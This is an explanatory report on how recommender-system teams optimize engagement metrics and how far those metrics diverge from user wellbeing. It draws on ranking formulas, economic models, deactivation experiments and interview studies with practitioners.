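# Industry product teams and the gap between engagement metrics and user wellbeing

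## What do recommender teams measure, and what is it meant to stand for?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each person who uses a service. Facebook's Feed, YouTube's suggested videos and TikTok's "For You" page each use one. The engineers, researchers and product managers who build these systems mostly try to raise engagement, which is user behaviour that the service can record as it happens, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Their employers describe the purpose differently. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Ranking and Content*, an undated public page, that Facebook's goal is to show people posts that they "find valuable". Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, a German news report of August 2026, quotes Keith Coleman, vice president of product at the social network X, as wanting a system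 that people like and trust and that feels fair.

Server logs don't record value or fairness, so teams measure and optimize a proxy metric, a quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by a group that includes staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, defines engagement as behaviours in ordinary use "which are thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or somebody else. Under this definition, a behaviour can count as engagement even if its correlation with value has not been shown. User wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes and feels to them, is one of the things that engagement might track. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how the software uses behaviour to rank posts.

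### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Platforms differ in detail but follow nearly the same sequence. Moderation first removes items that break the rules. From the rest, which can number in the billions, a fast and rather crude program picks a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), Facebook starts with posts by a user's friends, Pages and groups, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. X describes a second pool of posts, from strangers, in the notes to its ranking code (the May 2026 version, in a third party's copy). Its software finds these posts by comparing a numerical summary of the user's history with numerical summaries of posts.

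For each candidate, a model then estimates how likely the user is to take each action on a list. X's list has 15 actions, including liking, replying and lingering on the post. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Meta says Facebook runs over 100 prediction models.

Recommender systems use past behaviour to predict how a user will react to a post. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, summarises the method as asking how people similar to this user reacted to posts similar to this one. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record on over half a million videos. Predictions for any single post are still weak. On most platforms users engage with less than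 1% of what the system recommends, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%.

The system then folds the predictions into one number per post. The formula that does this is the value model, and at its core it is a weighted sum over the possible actions:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Feeds order posts by score, with some adjustments. Most break up runs of posts from one author or of one type, and Facebook adds recommended posts and ads as a last step. The scoring formulas used in production often have hundreds of further terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms.

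Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, and people choose the weights. The next day's data will show if a probability is wrong, but click data cannot show that a weight is wrong in the same way, because a weight is a decision about how much to value a comment.

### A worked example

This example compares two posts using invented numbers. A like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 30. The weight for reshares is plausible, since Facebook once counted a reshare as 30 likes. Post A is a photo of a friend's new baby, and Post B is a complaint about cyclists.

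| | P(like), weight 1 | P(comment), weight 15 | P(reshare), weight 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.09 |

B's score is nearly twice A's, although the user is more than twice as likely to like A. B ranks higher because of its 3% chance of a comment and 2% chance of a reshare. With the same predictions but every weight set to 1, A would rank first, scoring 0.12 to B's 0.09.

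Real weights can be just as steep. X put working values into its public code in August 2026, and in that release copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report. Negative actions can swamp the rest. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72 in early December 2026, against 0.708 for a like. At those values a 1% chance that the user rejects a post cancels a 79% chance that the user likes it. Such figures date quickly. Mick has the same weight at −43.2 in August. Twitter, as X used to be, also changed its file of weights after publishing an earlier formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

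Facebook asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what people would say about other posts. Suppose the predicted chance of a yes is 0.7 for post A and 0.4 for post B, and the prediction has weight *w* in the ranking score. Post A now scores 0.55 + 0.7*w*, and post B scores 1.09 + 0.4*w*. A ranks first only if 0.3*w* exceeds 0.54, or *w* exceeds 1.8. With *w* at 1, B still leads by 1.49 to 1.25, and the user sees the same order as before. A company can therefore truthfully say that surveys feed into its ranking without disclosing the weight, which determines whether they change the order.

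Platforms often want the weights *w* that maximize long-term retention (the share of users who keep coming back over weeks or months), but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments give less biased estimates, but they have to be large and long, so a team can test only a few of the possible combinations. Records of past use are plentiful and give more precise estimates, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways that nobody can convincingly adjust for. Teams therefore have to choose the weights partly by judgement.

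### How a change gets launched

The organization that uses the formula has targets of its own. An engineer might propose adding the survey term with *w* at 2. After checking the change on stored data, the team runs an A/B test, typically for one or two weeks. It gives the new ranking to a random sample of users, leaves other users on the old one, and compares the two groups' metrics. Because assignment is random, the team can attribute any difference beyond noise to the change. The test might show that "worth your time" answers improve by 2%, comments fall by 3% and daily visits fall by 0.2%.

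At a launch review, the people responsible for the product decide whether that is a good trade. They usually check the results against guardrail metrics, which are measures that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit if it is to launch. If the limit on daily visits is a fall of 0.1%, the survey term fails, regardless of what users said about their time.

Stray and colleagues describe this stage as a negotiation among internal stakeholders. Their example is a news recommender that is meant to show more politically diverse articles, and its guardrail protects diversity rather than traffic. Once diversity has gone up, a numeric limit stops later launches from eroding it. A guardrail can therefore protect wellbeing as easily as traffic, if the company has a wellbeing measure and is willing to use it this way. Their account draws on the experience of co-authors in industry, and they warn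 that companies have published little about how this is done in practice.

Beyond individual launches, a team commonly has a main metric, such as daily active users, and a target for the quarter or half-year. To measure the combined effect of its launches, it may withhold all the new features from a holdout group of users and compare that group with other users after 6 to 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues separate four things that people can mean when they say that a platform "maximizes" something: the headline goal of the company or team, the gain over the holdout group, the metrics that decide a launch, and the terms in the ranking formula.

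The terms in the formula are the system's objective. The team's objective consists of the headline goal, the holdout gain and the launch metrics, and either objective can change without the other. If tests show that the survey term raises retention, a team whose only goal is retention will add it. The formula then includes users' stated opinions, although the team's goal hasn't changed. Management can also give the team a new goal, such as better survey scores, but the weights stay the same until someone finds a change that passes review. Outsiders who read X's published code can see the system's objective but not the targets staff have to meet that quarter.

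A/B tests also limit which effects a team can notice. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan imagines several people quitting an app. One feels bad after a two-hour session and opens the app less often, which a short test will pick up. Another concludes after six months that the app has been entertaining but has done them no lasting good. By then the team has launched many other changes and can't tell which one drove this person away. Companies run a few very long tests for important decisions. One at Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Even a test of that length can't detect damage to elections or public debate, because the damage affects the comparison group too.

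### Why behaviour replaced ratings

Early recommender systems asked people to rate what they read or watched. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens filtered posts on the Usenet discussion forums using ratings that readers gave with a single keystroke, and Netflix's early recommenders used stars, according to *Beyond Engagement*, the non-profit Partnership on AI's account of its 2020 workshop with researchers and product managers. But it proved hard to get people to rate everything, and by the mid-2000s Google News was relying on click histories.

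YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views, even though they also had thumbs-up ratings and surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more views to learn from. Behavioural data is also available immediately and for each post. Evidence of whether a video did the viewer any good might take half a year to collect, which is too late to help choose the next one.

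The drawback is that much of this behaviour involves very little thought. On TikTok, users swipe from one video to the next without selecting any. Narayanan gives the example of a woman who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the expert doesn't fit her stereotype of one. She then lingers on an angry video that she enjoys in the moment, and it counts as a success in the data even though she later regrets watching it.

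### Enjoyment, regret and wellbeing

Whether engagement is good for a user depends on which of several states it reflects. Momentary enjoyment is how a video feels while it plays. Satisfaction on reflection is what the user thinks of the time afterwards, which a "worth your time" question roughly measures for one post. Wellbeing concerns the user's life as a whole, and a single video will rarely change it. Compulsive use is a loss of control, as when someone repeatedly means to stop after ten minutes and can't. Someone can enjoy an evening of clips, wish the next morning that they had gone to bed, and be no less happy with their life. A learner can find a language lesson tedious and be glad of it for years. A long session is compatible with all of these states, so a team can't tell from watch time alone which of them it has produced.

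Wellbeing is the hardest of them to quantify. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on its definition. Researchers measure the subjective side by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", and public bodies add objective facts such as crime rates. According to Partnership on AI, the engineering association IEEE recommends testing a product by measuring wellbeing before and after a change and comparing the result with the trend among non-users. This is a reasonable way to audit a feed, but it can't help a recommender choose between two posts.

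People also disagree about which state should count when states conflict. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents this dispute as a fictional meeting of technology executives looking for a metric. One executive wants to optimize what people do, corrected by occasionally asking them whether it is what they most want to be doing. A colleague would rather minimize the regret that users report when they review their past activity. The company's ethicist replies that regret misleads too, since nobody knows whether they would have regretted the alternative more. The ethicist proposes learning from older users or from experts on the good life, which the first executive calls paternalism.

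Behaviour alone can't show what people want. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing. Under a model that assumes people choose what they want, this person wants to smoke. The charge of paternalism still has some merit, because a team that overrides its users' choices needs some view of what a good life is. Asking users about regret at least lets them judge for themselves, which may be why "worth your time" questions appeal to companies that want to look neutral.

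### Goodhart's law

An imperfect proxy can be useful, but a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. School tests are the usual example. When scores start to decide which pupils move up, teachers teach to the test, and the scores become a less reliable measure of what pupils know.

The team would have had a good reason for the comment weight of 15 if, across ordinary posts, those that drew more comments also got better "worth your time" answers. But that relationship would hold only on average, because people comment when a friend has news and also when a stranger has written something infuriating. The feed shows only the top few of several hundred candidates. If provocation can draw more comments than good news ever does, infuriating posts that are rare in the pool will be common at the top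 of the feed, even if nobody cheats.

Authors then adapt. One notices that comments add a lot to a post's score and writes post C, "Bet you can't name a city without the letter A." It has a 0.02 chance of a like, 0.08 of a comment and 0.01 of a reshare, and a 0.2 chance that the user would call it worth their time. Its engagement score is 0.02 + 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.52, ahead of both A and B. A survey weight of 1.9 was enough to lift the baby photo (A) over B, but at that weight C scores 1.90 and A scores 1.88. The team now has to raise the weight above 1.94 to put A first, and the next author will try something else. The correlation that justified the comment weight was real, but it held only while nobody was writing posts to exploit it.

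Clickbait is the best-known case outside the classroom. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign of value, but Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". YouTube responded in 2012 by adding watch time to its objective. Cunningham and colleagues note that clicks dropped at first and retention rose in the longer run. X was still making this kind of repair in late 2026. Mick reports that X's code now labels posts that push people to reply and that, according to X's description, predicted replies do not count towards a labelled post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

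Each time a team replaces a flawed metric, it adopts another proxy. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that a platform that switches from clicks to time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction, which is harder to measure.

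## How far do engagement and user wellbeing come apart?

Engagement is a proxy for user wellbeing, so some gap between them is unavoidable, and a small one might not justify a redesign. Economic models show how the gap could become large even if a company only wants to please its users. Field experiments, which give an idea of its actual size, have found a lot of use that people would rather avoid, but only small changes in mood when people cut back or leave.

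### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a host who puts out a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. But the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of a refill.

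Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user works through a feed one item at a time and goes straight on to the next if an item appeals to the impulsive self. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing it won't be in control for the whole visit. Only what the reflective self gets out of the visit counts as value to the user.

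Let *v* be the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more, and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. At first the user wants to be there, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the two phases gives:

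items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

A user who expects a negative net value stays away. The table puts invented numbers into the formulas, with *W* at 1.

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
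| More moreish, better items | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a team A/B tests the two feeds that lengthen the average visit from 5 items to 8. If the test only counts items, both feeds will show the same result, even though the one with longer-lasting interest raises net value by 60% and the more moreish one cuts it by 60%.

If the team keeps raising *p* and changes nothing else, visits get longer until *p* reaches 5/6. At that point the user views 10 items and gains nothing on balance, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the version with the most engagement is worth nothing to the user. The team would see steady growth, and then a heavy user would abruptly delete the app.

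The last row of the table differs from the junk-food case because the items get better as they get more moreish. A funny video, for example, can keep the impulsive self watching and also be what the reflective self came for. Engagement and value therefore rise together, at least for a while, so a rule against everything that appeals to impulse would also deprive users of some value. But if *p* goes on to 0.8 and *v* keeps rising at the same rate, to 2.64, the user views 9 items and net value drops to 4.2.

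The company in this model has no profit motive and goes wrong only because it infers what people want from what they do. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee how a visit will go, which limits the harm because nobody opens an app they expect to leave them worse off. That assumption is doubtful, since Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2022) found experimental evidence that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. Such people could keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off.

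### Value that clicks do not register

Engagement and wellbeing can diverge even when users have full self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick the best option in front of them. In each round the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, with an average of zero. Choices also vary somewhat at random, so a user occasionally picks a niche item anyway.

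Engagement in this model is the chance that the user picks something, which is 84% when the platform offers two popular items. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers it to 76% for anyone who isn't a fan. If fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement never shows a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type. About nine in ten non-fans pass over the niche item the first time, and the system returns to showing them popular items. Fans choose the niche item, and the system keeps offering it to them. For a patient platform, which weights each interaction at 99% of the one before, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises user value by 53.4%. For a platform that counts only the current round, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise user value by 29.3%.

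The gain is so large because the model assumes that the rarer fans are, the more each one values a niche item. If one user in a thousand is a fan, that person values a niche item at 999. Averaged over all thousand users, this adds about 1 per round to the 1.86 that the popular-only feed provides, and the addition stays about the same however rare fans become. Engagement hardly changes, because a fan's click counts the same as anyone else's.

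Few real tastes can be that extreme. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which tastes varied more smoothly and the platform knew nothing about them in advance, and the conflict appeared when niche items appealed to few enough people. The 53% figure shows that a gap can be large and can be closed with little loss of engagement, but it isn't an estimate of the gap on any actual service. Even that small a loss would fail a launch review if the guardrail on engagement were 0.1%.

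### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

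Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than those in the chronological feed. The SD measures how widely ratings spread, and a shift of that size would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Twitter's internal A/B tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the extra time came with only slightly higher ratings. Users rated the algorithm's selection of political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

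Anger may explain the difference. Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets, and made readers angrier. They also made readers a little happier, by 0.12 SD, so the ranking raised emotion in general as well as hostility.

The researchers then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement feed. But most of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want might satisfy them and still do little for public debate. The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, though, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

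Later experiments let people arrange feeds themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together news feeds that had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than random feeds did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports no correlation between ranking posts by engagement and ranking them by values participants had chosen. These results are closer to Milli and colleagues' findings for political tweets than to their findings for tweets overall, where engagement tracked preference slightly. All three studies measure what people say they want to see, which is closer to satisfaction on reflection than to wellbeing.

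### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured unwanted use. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, one randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

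Another random assignment gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People can open Instagram less often without a tool, so those who would pay for limits expect to give in without them.

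The economists estimate from these responses that participants would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% had said at the outset that they didn't want to change how much time they spent on their phones.

Despite the 31% figure, cutting this use improved wellbeing only slightly, by 0.09 SD in the group that earned money and 0.04 SD in the group with limits. Only the larger improvement was statistically significant. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

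The two findings are compatible, because people can overuse something that is good for them on balance. The economists estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total. Their own and others' estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. In the survey, most participants said their smartphone made their life better, and 19% said it made their life worse.

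The 31% figure may be out of date because short videos have spread across most platforms since 2020. It may also have been too low originally, since weighting the sample to match the US population raises it. But the effect of the limit tool is probably partly due to the surveys, which walked people through setting their limits.

### What happens when people leave

Other researchers have paid people to give up a platform altogether. The largest such trial, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 US presidential election. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 for staying off for one week, so that everyone spent some time off the platform. Afterwards, participants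 reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook effect is about a fifth of what a typical psychological treatment achieves. An earlier four-week Facebook trial by some of the same researchers found an improvement of 0.09 SD.

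Among Instagram users, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group. On Facebook, people over 35 improved more than younger ones. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirming.

Meta employees co-wrote the study. Under the terms of the partnership, the independent academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. (Meta's internal deactivation study, by contrast, became public through court records.) The study's design is a bigger reason for doubt than its funding. Everyone in the sample had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, which excludes people who value the platform more highly, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study.

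Switching to other apps also complicates the trial's results. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time in other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. The trial therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps, such as YouTube and TikTok. If all of these are bad for people in the same way, giving up one will have little measurable effect. *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is consistent with this. Participants who restricted all digital media reported higher life satisfaction and less loneliness and stress, while those who restricted only social media reported more mindfulness but also more negative emotion.

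Participants also left while their friends stayed. This matters if many people use social media because other people do, as Sunstein (2026) concludes in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*.

In the most recent trials, limiting time on social apps did not improve mental health compared with normal use. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults by psychologists at Carleton University in Canada. In three of them, the psychologists told some participants to keep their top three social apps to 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The fourth used a 60-minute cap with daily reminders.

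Hardly anyone kept to the caps, however. Participants in the first three experiments started at nearly three hours a day, and those with a cap cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026), just 10% of 346 people in the time-limit groups stayed under 30 minutes. The experiments show that telling people to cut down doesn't work, but they don't rule out a benefit from cutting down. Participants may have been unable to stop, or they may not have cared much about a researcher's cap, and their screen-time records would look the same in either case.

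### The dispute over effect sizes

Meta-analyses disagree about whether restricting social media use improves wellbeing. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 trials and, in Dolan's summary, found a modest average gain. A year earlier, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson had pooled 27 experiments and found an effect no different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed Ferguson's data, objecting that he had ignored how long people cut down for, and concluded that there are benefits. Averaging short and long breaks would hide the effects of both if, for example, a day without Instagram is mostly irritating but a month is mostly pleasant.

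Studies without random assignment tend to report more striking results. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to take a week off, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and their anxiety by 16.1%. People who volunteer for a detox probably expect to feel better, and without a randomized control group, the study couldn't measure how much of the change came from that expectation. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) describes a study of 2,358 frequent users aged 18 to 24 who had depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. Two years later, 57% of those who had cut down no longer had all four, compared with 49% of those who hadn't. Some participants may have cut down because they were already recovering.

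The disagreement is sharper about teenagers, and the evidence is weaker because the trials above recruited adults. A chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) finds "overwhelming evidence" of direct harms such as cyberbullying and sextortion, and "compelling evidence" of indirect ones such as depression. It argues that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) replies that time on social media predicts "basically zero" about young people's mental health once researchers control for personality, family and school.

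Survey data don't settle how far engagement and wellbeing diverge. In *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) analysed answers from over 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours of use rose. The pattern was less consistent among boys. A single survey can't show whether time online makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls spend more time online. Statistical controls don't reliably solve this problem. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their deactivation data, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions. This is equally a reason to doubt Ferguson's "basically zero" and the alarming correlations.

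Direct harms can be serious even if the average mood of a platform's users doesn't change, as when a blackmailer targets a teenager through the platform.

### What usage logs leave open

People tap the same way whether they value what they are doing or feel compelled to do it, so even a perfect record of every tap would not separate the two kinds of use. A product team needs other information to do that, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest possible sources.

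A survey after each visit could show how reported value changes with the length of the visit. If value rises and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. Even with few answers, a team could better judge how far to trust its engagement data. The team could also interrupt the feed with a suggestion to take a break. Users who still want more will continue, while those staying only on impulse will tend to leave, so many departures right after the interruption would be a warning sign. Asking people how much time they had meant to spend gives a similar measure, although a team shouldn't minimize unwanted time for its own sake, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted time.

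These methods depend on assumptions about what a break or an answer reveals, and a team can't derive those assumptions from the data. So does a simpler check, counting how many people come back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so longer visits from fewer people would point to moreishness. But the model leaves out habit. In the 2020 experiment, participants kept using social media less for weeks after their payments ended, apparently because they had got out of the habit. This suggests that habit can also bring people back to an app, and a team that treats retention as proof of value will count those visits as satisfaction.

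## How do engineers and product managers describe the gap in interviews?

Usage logs can't show a team whether people value the time they spend on its product, so the team's beliefs about its metrics matter a lot. In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), an interview study of social media users, participants thought that companies deliberately "prioritize attention and engagement over users' well-being". People who build such products give more varied answers. Some think the metrics are wrong, while others defend them as the best available or take returning users as proof of good service. One Netflix engineer doubted that the question of a gap means much until somebody can measure it.

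### Who the researchers interviewed

For *The Unseen Teen*, a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, Lenhart and Owens interviewed workers at social media and gaming companies and asked them directly how they think about teenagers' wellbeing. In *Let Kids Wonder, Question and Make Mistakes*, Landesman, Radesky and Hiniker (2023) asked similar questions in interviews with people who make digital products for children.

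Two other studies interviewed recommender teams about related goals. *Practitioners Versus Users* (Chen, Piao and colleagues, 2022) compared practitioners' and users' views of a Chinese platform that recommends restaurants and other local services. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) asked about fairness, meaning roughly whether a recommender treats different groups of users and creators equally. Like wellbeing, fairness has no agreed metric, so the study gives some idea of what teams do with such a goal. Finally, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) asked software engineers of all sorts what ethical concerns they had had at work and what they did about them.

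| Study | Practitioners interviewed | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenhart and Owens | About 25, in various roles | Well-known social media and gaming companies | Published 2021 |
| Landesman and colleagues | 24, including designers, producers and founders | 17 makers of children's products | Spring and summer 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 (6 algorithm engineers, 2 product managers, 2 software architects), plus 20 users | One platform in China | April and May 2021 |
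| Yan and colleagues | 11 machine learning engineers and researchers | Seven companies with over a billion customers each | Three weeks in 2022 |
| Widder and colleagues | 21, from a survey of 115 | Mostly outside the largest technology companies | 2022 |

Together the five studies include interviews with about 90 practitioners. The researchers recruited only 21 of them for their work on recommender systems, and asked those 21 about other values. Lenhart told Fairbrother (2021) on the *Safeguarding Podcast* that researchers had talked a great deal to users but not much to the people who make the products. The interviews are also getting old, and even those in the 2025 paper date from 2022.

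Everyone in these samples volunteered. Landesman and colleagues invited 42 companies and recruited participants from 17. Widder and colleagues sought engineers who already had ethical concerns, so their study can't show how common such concerns are. Chen and colleagues studied a single platform, and some of their team already worked with practitioners in that industry.

Confidentiality also limits what participants say. Yan and colleagues told participants not to reveal revenue or upcoming products, and let them choose written notes instead of a recording because some worried about accidentally revealing company information. Landesman and colleagues signed non-disclosure agreements when companies asked. They also warn that people may have described their work differently because they knew researchers were recording them. The interviews are better evidence of how practitioners reason than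 of how many hold each view.

### Criticism of engagement metrics

Some staff describe the gap much as outside critics do. In the report chapter *Levers of Change for Regulators and Civil Society*, Lenhart and Owens (2021) quote a worker who regretted how far conspiracy theories had spread on a platform. The posts were legal and didn't really break the hate speech rules, but the worker wished somebody had been there to say, "Maybe it's getting clicks but it doesn't have good intrinsic value socially."

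Landesman and colleagues heard similar complaints. One participant explained that designers of ad-funded products aim for longer visits: "So you're building more and more hooks there." Another said that video platforms, games and social tools are mostly designed to attract and hold children's attention. This participant thought the loss of wellbeing came partly from children missing out on other things they could have been doing.

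Both participants were talking about the industry at large. When the interviewers asked how companies assess their own products after release, the second participant named minutes per video and minutes per user. It may be easier to criticize a metric when a competitor uses it. Or this participant may have disliked their own company's metric just as much but had no alternative.

A third participant wanted open-ended play, with children logging in whenever they felt like it, but said their company needed daily, weekly and monthly active users and "a sustained amount of people using it". The same participant also wanted to know how often children ask to read outside the app. Another wanted to ask parents whether their child was sleeping, eating and getting on with other children. Participants said such measurements were out of scope for now.

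The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of music recommenders. In *Captivating Algorithms* (2019), he reports that they tended to describe their purpose as "hooking" people, and he connects this way of talking to the rise of retention as a measure of success.

### Making do with the best available number

At the Chinese platform, practitioners mostly defended their metrics, though they knew what the metrics didn't measure. The team there first tests a new model on past data using a score called AUC, the probability that the model ranks an item the user liked above one the user disliked. If the model does well enough, the team tries it on live traffic and judges it by click-through and purchase rates. One engineer called accuracy the most important indicator because it "directly relates to commercial benefits and determines user experiences". The engineer was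 treating the company's interest and the user's as the same thing, at least for practical purposes.

The same engineer also saw that if the team optimizes only for accuracy, users may get bored with repetitive recommendations and leave. The team therefore adjusts the ranked list by rule, for instance by requiring at least three categories among the top ten items. Novelty is harder to measure than the number of categories. Nobody had found a convincing metric for whether someone would like an unfamiliar restaurant, so the team had to postpone direct work on novelty.

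Users of the platform cared about variety at least as much, and some put it ahead of accuracy. One complained that the system "traps me in a boring circle". But counting categories didn't measure what they wanted. Several found the more varied lists messy, with items turning up for no apparent reason, and one said too many irrelevant categories made him want to leave. Another said if the system showed her one particular food, she would feel sick and might eat nothing. The usual metrics would record this the same way as any other recommendation she didn't click.

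Makers of children's products face the same problem with learning. One producer relied "purely" on how often children clicked on a piece of content and played it. Someone else in the industry thought you almost had to watch the child play and hear them talk about it. A few companies test for learning and set objectives for every piece of content. But most participants in Landesman and colleagues' study observed children most closely before release, mainly to see whether they could use the product.

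Lenhart told Fairbrother that workers had no common definition of "digital wellbeing". Some meant mental health, others included physical health or exposure to ideas, and a few doubted that it was separate from ordinary wellbeing. Investors and other backers wanted figures, and screen time became the default measure because companies could easily count it. Lenhart objected that an hour of screen time might go to a supportive group or to a political fight, so it is no better a proxy than watch time.

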